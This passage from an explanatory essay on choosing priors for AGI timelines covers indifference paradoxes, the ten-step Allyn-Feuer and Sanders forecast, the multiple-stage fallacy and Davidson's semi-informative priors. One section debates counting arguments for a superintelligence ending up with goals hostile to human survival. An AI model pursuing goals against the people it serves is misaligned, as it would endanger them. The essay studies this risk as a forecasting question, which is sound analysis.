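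He supports this with a story about a secret message concerning land and sea. A logician has written two code books, and the number that means "sea" in one means "not sea" in the other. We expect to use the first book, then learn that we'll be using the second. If we know nothing about the message's subject, the switch shouldn't change how credible we find what each number stands for. So we must believe "sea" and "not sea" to the same degree, and the same goes for every other pair of opposites. Since a broader claim can't have less support than a narrower one it includes, all the degrees must be equal.

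Norton therefore accepts the conclusion that White considers absurd, that for someone in complete ignorance, an area of 1–2 square feet and an area of 1–4 square feet have the same standing. Likewise, transformative AGI by 2043, by 2060 and not at all each get *I*. This *I* can't be 1/2 or any other probability, because the probability that one of two mutually exclusive outcomes happens is the sum of their probabilities, while in Norton's state of ignorance the combined outcome gets *I* again.

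His argument explains well why every rule above needed some knowledge to start with. But a forecaster cannot multiply *I* by a likelihood ratio, and so cannot update by the food inspector's method. Others have tried to save indifference by representing ignorance with a set of probabilities instead of one. According to *Principles of Indifference* (Eva 2019), philosophers widely reject the principle, at least in its standard form, because of the paradoxes.

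### Counting arguments about AI goals

A similar dispute concerns what advanced AI systems would want. Some people who expect disaster from AI use a counting argument. A superintelligent machine could have any of an enormous number of goals, they say, and only a tiny fraction of those are compatible with human survival. So unless its training strongly favours friendly goals, the machine will probably end up with one of the others.

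In 2026 a writer on the forum LessWrong used Bertrand's chord to attack this reasoning. The writer argued that calling a machine's goals "random" means nothing until we know the process that selects them. Counting goals requires reducing a complicated mind to something we can count, and the proportions depend on how we do it, much as Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on some maps. The writer did not reject all counting arguments, but gave them less weight the further they were from how AI systems are trained.

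One commenter replied that this only moved the problem up a level. Under almost any way of laying out the space of possible goals, the commenter argued, friendly goals take up a very small share unless we build in a lot of specific information favouring them. For example, among all possible settings of the weights in a colossal neural network, some would presumably produce a superintelligence, but only a vanishing fraction of those would be friendly. The commenter also suggested sampling goals by description length, as Solomonoff might, and was willing to bet at nearly a million to one that the result would not be a machine devoted to building anime cat-girls.

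The writer's best response was an analogy with evolution. Of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, almost none would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain tissue. Yet intelligent animals with legs are common, because evolution didn't select sequences at random. The share of friendly goals in some abstract space likewise tells us little, because we don't know how hard it would be to build a training process that reliably produces friendly machines. The commenter largely agreed that most of the work lies in understanding training, but thought that counting goals still gives a starting point. The commenter also asked anyone who refuses to state a probability to consider a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does, assuming the outcome can't otherwise affect them.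 Refusing the bet seems absurd, and accepting it implies at least a rough probability.

The bet shows that people can act on rough probabilities without a neutral list. But the odds are so lopsided that almost any probability would justify taking the bet, so accepting it reveals very little about a person's actual probability.

If the commenter's main reply works, it is because the numbers are so extreme. When friendly goals are one in a trillion on one way of counting and one in a billion on another, the choice between the two hardly matters. But for the arrival of transformative AGI by a given date, lists that a reasonable person might draw up have already produced priors of 1/3, 2/5, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, so the choice of list can determine whether arrival is more likely than not. The reply would apply to a narrower claim, such as that the first transformative system will start work on a particular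 Tuesday in 2043, because almost any sensible list would make that improbable.

Counting physical possibilities instead of scenarios would not justify the extreme numbers, because people can deliberately build things that would almost never arise by chance. Almost no arrangement of metal flies, yet thousands of aeroplanes are in the air, and the same reasoning applies to the atoms in a data centre, almost no arrangement of which would do anyone's job. The example of the legs applies even more strongly here, since companies are deliberately searching for machines that can do human work. How likely they are to succeed by a given date depends on how well that search is going, which a forecaster has to learn from evidence.

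## What happens when transformative AGI is broken into necessary steps?

The lists so far consist of whole futures. A forecaster can also list the things that must all happen before transformative AGI exists, such as better algorithms and cheaper computing, and give each a probability. This treats transformative AGI as a conjunction, which happens only if every part happens, rather than a disjunction, which needs only one.

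Suppose transformative AGI requires ten steps and the forecaster knows nothing about any of them. If she treats each step as a coin toss, her prior is 1/1,024, or about 0.1%, as it was for the ten fields of work. If she instead lists eleven outcomes, one for each step at which the effort might first fail and one for success, and gives each equal probability, her prior is 1/11, or about 9%. If she lists only success and failure, her prior is 1/2.

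The list of eleven gives the first step a 10/11 chance of success, the next step 9/10 if the first succeeds, and so on down to 1/2 for the last, and these fractions multiply to 1/11. So she is 91% confident of whichever step she happened to write down first. A prior of 1/2 for the whole requires even more confidence in the steps, about 93% on average, since 0.93^10 is roughly 1/2. If she gave each step a 1/2 chance instead, she would be almost certain of failure.

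### A forecast with ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used this method to forecast transformative AGI by 2043, but with researched estimates instead of equal shares. They set human cost at $25 an hour, so AI must do most human work for less than that. Each probability in the table assumes that the steps above it have succeeded, and the last column shows the product of all the probabilities up to that row.

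| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| We invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| We invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs drop below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| We invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| We massively increase production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
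| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't derail progress | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

All ten figures are judgements. For the running costs, the pair averaged the chance of success over the range of computing power that an early AGI might need, from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵ operations per second. They estimated the chance of a depression at 0.5% per year, or about 10% over twenty years, and the 95% in the table implies that only about half of those depressions would delay transformative AGI past 2043.

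Their forecast for 2100 is 41%, about a hundred times their earlier figure of 0.4%. Sanders later guessed 3% for 2053, "without much thought". Giving each of the ten steps a 50% chance would produce 1/1,024 for all three dates, so the increase comes entirely from judgements about how much can happen in the extra time.

The result still depends heavily on the number of steps. The ten probabilities have a geometric mean of about 58%, and their product is only about four times the 1/1,024 that ten 50% probabilities would give. To reach the contest judges' 10% to 45%, the steps would have to average 79% to 92%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to substitute their own numbers and expect them to have trouble getting above 10%. They also admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds".

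They therefore propose checking whether they have overlooked parallel paths to transformative AGI and whether each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. They believe their forecast passes both checks. They chose generic steps that don't depend on any particular algorithm, and their one firm technical assumption is that transformative AGI by 2043 would almost certainly run on semiconductor chips from expensive factories. They say they would have given much lower probabilities to the growth in chip production if they hadn't assumed the earlier successes. They also assumed that a world on its way to transformative AGI has a higher risk of war, regulation and engineered pandemics, and a lower risk of natural pandemics.

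### Do the later probabilities take the earlier successes into account?

One commenter on the forecast objected that we can multiply probabilities only if the events are independent. That is true of unconditional probabilities, but conditional ones always multiply correctly:

*P*(*A* and *B* and *C*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* given *A*) × *P*(*C* given *A* and *B*)

If a forecaster's probabilities are consistent, she can split a step in two or merge two steps without changing the product. Equal shares don't have this property, which is the best argument for using judgements instead. But conditional probabilities are hard to judge.

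The best-known example is the statistician Nate Silver's estimate, in August 2015, that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. As Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts, Silver named six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. At 50% each, the chance of surviving all six is 1/64, or about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had survived four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of surviving the other two, while Trump's chance on prediction markets was about 75%.

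In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky used this case to name a pattern in which someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, multiplies their probabilities and gets a very small number. He thinks this usually happens because people mistakenly use unconditional probabilities or don't adjust them enough, forget that there may be other ways to reach a stage, and prefer middling probabilities to extreme ones.

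A simple model shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose a forecaster thinks that transformative AGI is equally likely to be easy, with a 95% chance of success at each of ten steps, or hard, with a 30% chance at each. Before any step has been attempted, each has a 62.5% chance of success, and multiplying ten of these probabilities gives 0.9%. But success at the first step would be evidence that the problem is easy, so the probability should rise to 79% for the second step, 89% for the third, and close to 95% for the later ones. The correct product is 30%. A forecaster who raises the later probabilities too little will get an answer between 0.9% and 30%. The right increase is hard to judge because she has to imagine being surprised several times in a row.

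Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Allyn-Feuer and Sanders presented their forecast, looked for this mistake and found some likely cases. Much of the risk from war came from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which is crucial to today's chip supply. But if chip production has already grown massively, as the earlier step requires, Taiwan should matter much less. Sanders called this a great criticism and acknowledged that the forecast may have stuck too closely to the present distribution of factories. Another commenter thought a depression would be far less likely than usual if AI were already doing a large share of the work. Sanders partly disagreed, because the forecast can't assume that AGI speeds up the building of factories it needs in order to exist.

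These corrections to the last five steps would not change the forecast much. Even if regulation, war and the other three posed no danger, the product would be only 1.1%, so any large error must be in the first five steps.

Yudkowsky's point about middling probabilities also applies to the probabilities given to each step. If each of ten steps truly has a 95% chance, the product is 60%, but a cautious person who gives each step 80% to avoid sounding overconfident gets 11%. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more steps.

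His other main example was an estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Jeff Kaufman, who made the estimate, defended it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), saying that he had used conditional probabilities, saw only one serious route to revival, and had wanted the answer to be high. He conceded that it is really hard to imagine having seen the earlier stages succeed, and that his first version had so many categories for unspecified problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure. He still recommends the method because it makes people think through what has to happen and counters their usual optimism about plans. He says businesses use it with fair success to estimate how many people will get through each stage of a sale.

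The success of sales forecasts only weakly supports the ten-step forecast, because a business can measure what share of visitors put something in the basket, while nobody has measured a rate for inventing the algorithms of transformative AGI. The evidence against the method is also weak. Kaufman points out that two examples can't show that the method usually gives low answers, and one of them, cryonics, hasn't been settled. Arbital grants that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low probability in advance. The markets' 75% reflected everything traders had learned by March, not just that Trump had survived four stages.

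### Are all ten steps necessary?

Perfect conditional probabilities would give the chance that all ten steps happen. To get the chance of transformative AGI, we have to add the cases in which it arrives anyway:

*P*(arrival) = *P*(all ten steps succeed) + *P*(arrival although some step fails)

The ten-step forecast sets the last term at zero. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano criticized this in a comment on the forum, arguing that the forecast requires success in every area, when a very good result in one could make up for a poor result in another.

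He compared it to five normal variables, each following a bell curve around its average. If they are independent, the chance that all five exceed their averages is 1/32, but the chance that their sum exceeds its average is 1/2. If success only takes an above-average sum, a forecaster who requires all five variables to be above average misses 15/16 of the successes. The parts of an AI system seem to trade off similarly. More efficient algorithms need fewer chips, and Christiano argued that a sufficiently powerful AI could manage with existing robots, while a weak one would need robots far better than a human body.

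Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had dealt with the problem by multiplying conditional probabilities, but that doesn't solve it. Christiano's five variables are independent, so 1/2 is already the correct conditional probability for each, and 1/32 is still the wrong answer to a question about their sum.

It is less clear how badly this affects the forecast. Christiano later added a note that part of his criticism was unfair, because the step on running costs does consider algorithms far more efficient than the brain. That step therefore already includes much of the trade-off. But he was then unsure what the separate probabilities of 60% for algorithms and 40% for learning added.

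Sanders explained the 60% as the chance of having algorithms by 2043 that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power. He thought higher figures were reasonable too. The 40% for learning reflects the time left for training. If AGI arrived in 2038, it would have only a few years to learn nearly every job, and some jobs give slow or costly feedback. He doubted, for example, that a system could become the world's best swimming instructor by practising on huge numbers of children. Christiano expected learning to be much less of an obstacle, since tens of thousands of copies can learn in parallel. Even without parallel learning, he argued, an AI running at ten times human speed could learn in two years what takes a human researcher twenty, and could then speed up all the remaining steps. Both came to see this as their main disagreement. If AI rapidly improves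 AI, several of the ten steps could be completed together.

They also tested the estimate of running costs against self-driving cars. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. Christiano thought that existing self-driving cars used about 10¹⁴, at most a millionth as much, although driving must occupy a fair part of the brain. He said that if the estimate were sound, it should be shocking that such cars work at all. Sanders called this an excellent argument and was open to changing his view, but he wasn't convinced. He calculated that their method would have given a range of 10¹⁴ to 10²³ for driving, which just includes Christiano's figure. He also noted that the cars had taken many years to develop and still couldn't handle crowded parking lots or unusual signs as well as people. Lowering the brain estimate by a factor of 10 to 100, he said, would add 10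 to 20 percentage points to the 16% probability for the running-costs step. With the other nine steps unchanged, the forecast would rise to between 0.65% and 0.9%.

Another commenter suspected that better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper running costs and better control of robots were all part of a single trend. If so, a neutral forecaster should count them as one step, which leaves seven steps instead of ten. This raises the coin-toss estimate from 1/1,024 to 1/128, and the estimate based on the list of first failures from 1/11 to 1/8.

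### Counting routes to success

The same commenter also noticed that the forecast has five steps for events that might derail progress, such as a war, and none for events that might speed it up. The commenter suggested three that could speed it up: an international race to build AGI, an expensive superintelligence that provides key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that pours money into the field. The commenter gave each a 5% chance of putting a world that was not on track for 2043 back on track.

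The commenter took from the original forecast a 1% chance that the first five steps succeed and a 38% chance that nothing then derails progress. The chance of at least one boost is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, so the new total is

0.99 × 0.14 + 0.01 × 0.38 ≈ 14.2%

which is over thirty times the original 0.4%. Sanders conceded that he and Allyn-Feuer "didn't explicitly allocate probability to those scenarios", that doing so gives much higher numbers, and that it is very reasonable to do so.

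This is an important concession, but the 14.2% is no more reliable than the 0.4%. The commenter acknowledged that worlds that are off track may miss 2043 by decades, so a boost would have to be much larger than the setbacks on the list. If each boost had a 1% chance, the total would be about 3%. The sum also treats every boosted world as safe from wars, regulation and the other setbacks. If those could still happen, the 14.2% would fall to about 6%. The figure also depends on how many boosts we think of. Ten boosts at 5% each would bring the total to 40%.

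TFD's forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this opposite error. If several routes lead to an outcome and no two can happen together, their probabilities add up. Suppose there are eight such routes, each with a true probability of 3%, for a total of 24%. Someone who gives each route 8%, which sounds reasonable, gets 64%. TFD rarely sees anyone write out such a sum. More often, people just say that the case for something is disjunctive and leave the impression that it must be likely. A disjunctive argument goes wrong only if it gives the routes too much probability, explicitly or not, and many such arguments are sound.

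Suppose there are ten routes to transformative AGI, any of which would be enough. Giving each route an independent 50% chance of success yields a prior of 1,023/1,024, or 99.9%. Dividing the probability equally among eleven outcomes, one for each route succeeding first and one for none succeeding, yields 10/11, or 91%. Listing only success and failure still gives 1/2. A forecaster who knows nothing and assigns 50% to each item can therefore start at 0.1% or 99.9%, depending on whether she lists ten requirements or ten routes.

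Real technologies can usually be reached by several routes, each with its own requirements, and most requirements can be met in more than one way. A careful decomposition would therefore list the main routes, multiply the probabilities of the steps along each one, and add the results while avoiding double counting. It would also need a catch-all for routes nobody has thought of.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

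Recent evidence on AI and software bears mainly on the 60% for algorithms. According to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), AI progress on longer software tasks was on or somewhat above trend that year. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This milestone is much lower than transformative AGI, and the date is only a forecast.

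Progress in software is weaker evidence about the 40% for learning, because a program can be tested in seconds but a swimming instructor can't. It has no direct bearing on robots, wars or pandemics. Raising the 60% for algorithms to 100% and changing nothing else would only increase the forecast from 0.4% to 0.67%. Christiano's argument implies that other estimates should rise too, since AI that automates its own research would also make learning, running costs and robots easier. Software progress therefore justifies a small increase in the forecast if we accept the ten steps as they stand, and possibly a very large one if we don't. The forecast is for 2043 and remains unresolved.

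## Can a prior be built from elapsed time and research effort instead?

A forecaster who lists futures or steps has to decide how many items to include. She could instead count the years that researchers have tried to build AGI without success. AI became a research field in 1956, at a workshop at Dartmouth College, and building AGI has been one of its central aims since. A rule that turned this number of years into a probability would not need a list of scenarios.

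### Laplace's rule of succession

The best-known rule of this kind is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the same probabilities as weighting Carnap's structures equally. Laplace asked how likely someone should think it is that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and spread his probability evenly over all values of *p* from 0 to 1.

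For AGI, the trials are years and all of them have failed. If we knew *p*, the chance of no success in *n* trials would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging this over all the values of *p* gives

*P*(no success in *n* trials) = ∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1)

After *n* failures, the chance that the next *m* trials fail too is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1) divided by 1/(*n* + 1), or (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

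Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) applies this rule to AGI, defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. This is a lower threshold than transformative AGI because it doesn't require robots. After 64 years without AGI, from 1956 to the end of 2020, the rule gives a probability of 16/81, or about 20%, that AGI will be developed in the next 16 years, by the end of 2036.

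He doesn't believe this figure, and the rule's forecasts for the early years show why. With yearly trials and no failures on record, it gives AGI a probability of 1/2 in the first year of research. With monthly trials, the first year contains twelve trials and the probability is 12/13. For the first ten years, the rule gives 83% with two-year trials, 91% with yearly trials and 99% with monthly ones. These forecasts differ only in how finely we divide time, so this is partition dependence again.

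After decades of failure, it makes little difference whether each trial is a month or a year. In months, the record up to 2020 is 768 failures, with 192 trials to come by the end of 2036. The rule then gives 192/961, or 20.0%, compared with 19.8% for yearly trials. The results are close because the only term in the formula that doesn't scale with the unit is the extra 1, which stands for one month or one year, and both are small compared with 64 years.

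Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil proposed a time-invariant version of the rule, which removes the dependence on the unit. When there have been no successes, it amounts to making the trials so short that the extra 1 no longer matters. After *T* years without success, the chance of another *t* years without success is

*T*/(*T* + *t*)

Only the ratio of the two periods matters, so measuring in years or months gives the same answer. For 2036, the formula gives exactly 20%. It always gives even odds that the search will end within a period as long as the one already past.

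The forecaster still has to decide when the search began. If she starts counting in 1800, the probability of success by 2036 is about 7%, and if she starts in 2000, it is about 44%. The formula is also useless at the start of the search, because when *T* is zero it makes immediate success certain.

Davidson gives the example of a building built a month ago. By this reasoning we should expect it to stand for about another month, but we know that most buildings last much longer. Similarly, the formula would have given even odds in 1957 that AGI would arrive within a year, which is far too optimistic because ambitious research rarely succeeds so quickly. A forecaster who starts with those odds will still be somewhat too optimistic after 64 years without AGI.

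### Davidson's model

Davidson therefore puts some general knowledge into the prior, which is why he calls it semi-informative. He imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956. Once a year, this person learns how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet, but learns nothing about what AI systems can do.

The model needs four inputs: a start date, a definition of a trial, a first-trial probability and a number of virtual successes. The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the very first trial, which Laplace's rule sets at 1/2. The number of virtual successes controls how fast failures lower that chance. The name comes from a way of reading Laplace's rule, which gives the answers of someone who had seen one success and one failure before the real record began. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, then after *n*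 failures the chance of success on the next trial is

1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

If the first-trial probability is 1/100, for example, fifty failures lower the chance of success to 1/600 when *v* is 0.1, 1/150 when *v* is 1, and 1/105 when *v* is 10. Davidson finds the drop to 1/600 much too large, because fifty failures are unsurprising when the chance of success is 1% a year. He finds the drop to 1/105 too small and prefers *v* between 0.5 and 1.

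Assuming complete ignorance about *p* doesn't determine this input, because statisticians have more than one standard way to express ignorance. The Jeffreys prior, for example, puts more probability near 0 and 1 than Laplace's even spread does. It has the same first-trial probability of 1/2 but half a virtual success instead of one, and using it lowers the forecast for 2036 from 20% to 11%.

Adjusting the first-trial probability to the trial length can stop the forecast from depending on whether trials are counted in months or years. Suppose the forecaster thinks that a project like AGI has a 10% chance of success in its first 20 years. With one virtual success, the first-trial probability is then 1/181 for yearly trials or 1/2,161 for monthly ones. After 64 years of failure, both give a 6.2% chance of success in the next 16 years. But the 10% is a judgement about research projects and doesn't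 follow from a rule of indifference.

### Where does the first-trial probability come from?

Davidson estimates it from four reference classes, which are groups of past or present cases that resemble AGI in some way. The probabilities in the table are for yearly trials.

| Reference class | Reasoning | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Eleven past successes took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; about 1/300 on a cautious view and 1/50 on an optimistic one |
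| Major technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | A high figure would imply an implausible number of breakthroughs each decade | Below 1/100, or perhaps 1/300 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | There have been perhaps two | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An unsolved one has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year | About 1/170 |

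He considers the research fields the most relevant class and the conjectures the least relevant, although the conjectures have the best data. He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300, and calls all four arguments fairly weak. His eleven successes, for instance, come from a list that leaves out failures, so he had to use his judgement to adjust for that.

Reviewers suggested other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold. Adding more ancient ambitions would presumably lower the estimate, so the forecaster is again choosing a list. But this kind of list is better than a list of scenarios, because people can check how long past projects took and argue about how closely they resemble AGI, whereas they can't use the historical record to decide whether "No takeoff" should count as one scenario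 or three.

### A worked example

Take a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success, yearly trials and a start in 1956. The chance that the first trial fails is 299/300, the chance that the second then fails is 300/301, and so on. After 64 failures, the chance that the next 16 trials fail as well is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

because everything else cancels. The probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 16/379, or 4.2%.

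If there is still no AGI at the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures and ten trials will remain, so the probability will be 10/379, or 2.6%. The table repeats the calculation for other first-trial probabilities, with Laplace's rule in the first row.

| First-trial probability | AGI within the first 100 years | By 2036, if none by end of 2020 | By 2036, if none by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
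| 1/2 | 99% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 9.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3,000 | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Six more years without AGI lower every forecast for 2036 to exactly 10/16 of its earlier value, because ten years remain instead of sixteen. A forecaster who started at 1/300 has learned very little from those six years about how hard AGI is. Her chance for the next year falls only from 1/364 to 1/370, and her chance for the sixteen years after 2026 is still 4.2%.

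Decades of failed attempts to build AGI are weaker evidence against its arriving soon than they seem. They do count against the view that AGI would come quickly, but they can't by themselves justify a 1% probability of AGI by 2036. As Davidson points out, a forecaster who gives that probability must have expected, before any research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

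The update to 2026 would be the same whether AI had made no progress in those six years or had come within a month of AGI. It also ignores how much money, labour and computing power went into the research, because it counts each year as one trial.

Ignoring what AI can do may also make the forecast too high for the near future. In 2021, Davidson thought that the state of AI might already rule out AGI within five years, and he suggested that readers who agreed assume no AGI by 2025. That assumption lowered his forecast for 2036, which combines several versions of the model, from 8.0% to 4.6%.

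### Years, researchers or computing power?

To account for effort, Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He uses percentages because he is unsure of even the order of magnitude of work required. A common economic model of research supports this choice, since it assumes that each 1% increase in total research improves the technology by a fixed percentage.

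He sets the first-trial probability so that the results match the yearly version if AI research grows by 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. But the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, so each year counts as about 2.6 trials. The 64 years of failure then count as about 164 trials, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 41. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, as before, the probability for 2036 is about 41/504, or 8%. Faster growth adds past failures, which lower the probability, and future trials, which raise it, but at this first-trial probability the future trials have the larger effect.

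In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing anyone has used to develop an AI system. The starting amount is what a dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020 the largest amount was about 3 × 10²³ operations, used for OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Davidson assumed that computing would become a hundred times cheaper by 2036, and that the largest project would then spend either $100 million or $100 billion. He tried four ways of turning these assumptions into a forecast and took 15% as his central figure.

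One of the four openly returns to indifference. It spreads 80% of the probability evenly between 10²¹ operations, roughly enough to run a brain-sized system for two weeks, and 10⁴¹, an estimate of all the computing that nervous systems did during evolution. Each of the twenty orders of magnitude therefore gets 4%. This gives 15% for 2036 with the lower spending and 29% with the higher. Like any even spread, it depends on the endpoints chosen and on measuring computing by its exponent.

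The yearly, researcher and computing versions give 4%, 8% and 15%. They measure the same history on different scales, so they disagree for the same reason that even spreads over wavelength and frequency do. The forecaster can at least give reasons for preferring one scale. If she thinks progress comes mainly from larger machines, she should count computing, but that choice depends on a belief about how AI works.

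The start date has a fairly small effect on the forecast when the first-trial probability is low. At 1/300 with yearly trials, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the forecast for 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the view that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers it to 0.2%, but only if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year in the twentieth century. If each year counts in proportion to technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 amounts to about 139 modern years, and the forecast is 3.1%.

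### Combining the versions

Davidson's central estimate combines the versions. Each of the three kinds of trial starts with a weight of 30%, and the remaining 10% goes to the possibility that AGI can never be built. He then adjusts the weights according to how well each version predicted that there would be no AGI by 2020.

The adjustment can matter a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. With yearly trials from 1956, the chances of no AGI by 2020 are 12%, 61% and 94%, respectively. Since AGI didn't arrive by then, the weights become about 7%, 36% and 56%, and the combined probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 9.5% to 5.4%.

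Davidson uses the example of a button to show that keeping the weights fixed would be inconsistent. Someone is 50% confident that the button never makes a sound, and 50% confident that each press has an even chance of making one. If he never changes those weights, he gives each press a 25% chance of making a sound, which implies a 58% chance of hearing at least one in three presses. But that chance can't be above 50%, because he is 50% confident that the button never makes a sound.

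The final estimate for 2036 is about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. For 2100 it is 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%. The ends of each range come from setting several inputs pessimistically or optimistically at once. Davidson says he set the weights by intuition.

Giving three kinds of trial equal starting weights also splits probability equally over a list, so the result depends on how the items are grouped. The plain average of 4%, 8% and 15% is 9%. If the four ways of using computing count as separate versions, the list has six items and the average is about 12%. If years get half the weight, and researchers and computing share the other half as two measures of effort, the average is about 8%. These results vary much less than those from the scenario lists because the versions being averaged differ less. The first-trial probability matters far more. The values that Davidson considers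 defensible, from 1/3,000 to 1/50, move the forecast based on years from 0.5% to 12%.

### The reviewers' objections

One objection is that research is not a series of identical trials. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because too many of the necessary discoveries had not yet been made. Davidson discussed this objection with two of his academic reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, and tested versions of the model in which AGI requires several independent achievements.

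Davidson kept the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at 25%. Requiring two achievements instead of one then raised the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast, by contrast, shrank with every step they multiplied in. Davidson's rose because he fixed the total for the century first, so adding achievements only moved probability from the early decades to later ones.

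The result depends on not knowing how many achievements remain. If three independent achievements are still missing after 64 years, and Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance by 2036, the chance of getting all three by then is 0.8%. Davidson expects other reasonable models to change his forecast by less than a factor of two, but says his argument for this isn't conclusive.

Another reviewer thought the central estimate was as reasonable as any other single number but wouldn't bet money on it. The reviewer argued that ten clever people could probably think of relevant factors the model omits, and that some events would change the chance of success partway through. A breakthrough might raise it, while a government hostile to AI research or a pre-emptive attack by a rival country might lower it.

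The reviewer's main complaint was that a single probability doesn't show how little we know. We give heads a probability of 1/2 both for a coin we know to be fair and for one we know nothing about, although our confidence in the two figures is very different. Davidson accepted that his result was only one perspective on when AGI will arrive. He also agreed that merging all the versions into one number suits people who maximise expected utility, but not those who use more cautious decision rules.

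### Who bears the burden of proof?

A prior also determines how much evidence a forecast needs, as Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He considers AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Many people say the idea that such AI will arrive this century is too wild to believe without extraordinary arguments. Karnofsky had the same reaction at first, and he tries to express that reaction as a prior.

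His main attempt counts centuries. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If our future is as long as our past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total, and only one can be the most important. If each is equally likely to be that one, this century's probability is between 1/100,000 and 1/1,000. Karnofsky puts it at 15–30%. To reach even 15%, he needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 180 if he starts from 1/1,000, or about 18,000 if he starts from 1/100,000.

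He replies that this is not an average century, even before we look at AI in detail. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and the first programmable computers are less than a hundred years old. If humanity has a 10% chance of starting a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, the chance of it starting in any one of them is about 1 in 1,000. His own estimate is still at least 100 times higher, so he accepts that some burden of proof remains.

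Using Davidson's forecast as the prior makes the burden of proof much lighter. Open Philanthropy published the forecast, and Karnofsky was its co-head when he wrote his essay. He quotes the forecast as 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. His own probabilities for transformative AI by those dates are more than 10%, about 50% and about two-thirds. He calls the forecast lower than his "but not much lower". For 2100, moving from 20% to two-thirds requires a likelihood ratio of 8, which is less than the food inspector got from a single infected dish.

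The two burdens of proof concern different claims, since AGI could arrive in a century that is not the most important one. But they show that nobody can say how much proof a forecast needs without choosing a prior. A sceptic who demands extraordinary evidence has to defend a prior based on counting centuries, and Karnofsky has to defend relying on a model with a first-trial probability of 1/300.

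Economic history raises the same problem. Growth has stayed at a few percent a year for about two centuries, which makes a sudden AI-driven boom look unlikely. Karnofsky says this record makes him especially sceptical of transformative AGI arriving by 2036. But over thousands of years, growth has mostly accelerated, and one projection of that longer trend has the economy growing explosively by some date between 2043 and 2065.

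### MacAskill and Ord on dividing time

The argument from centuries resembles one by the philosopher William MacAskill in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, where he doubted that ours is the most influential time. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that a prior should give more weight to early times than to later ones. An event that settles humanity's future for good can happen only once, so a late century can be decisive only if no earlier one was.

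Laplace's rule, with each century as a trial, is one way to build in this preference. After 100 centuries of civilisation without a decisive event, it gives the next century a probability of 1/102, or about 1%. This figure is the same however long the future will be, whereas equal shares would give each century a probability of one in ten million if civilisation lasts for a billion years.

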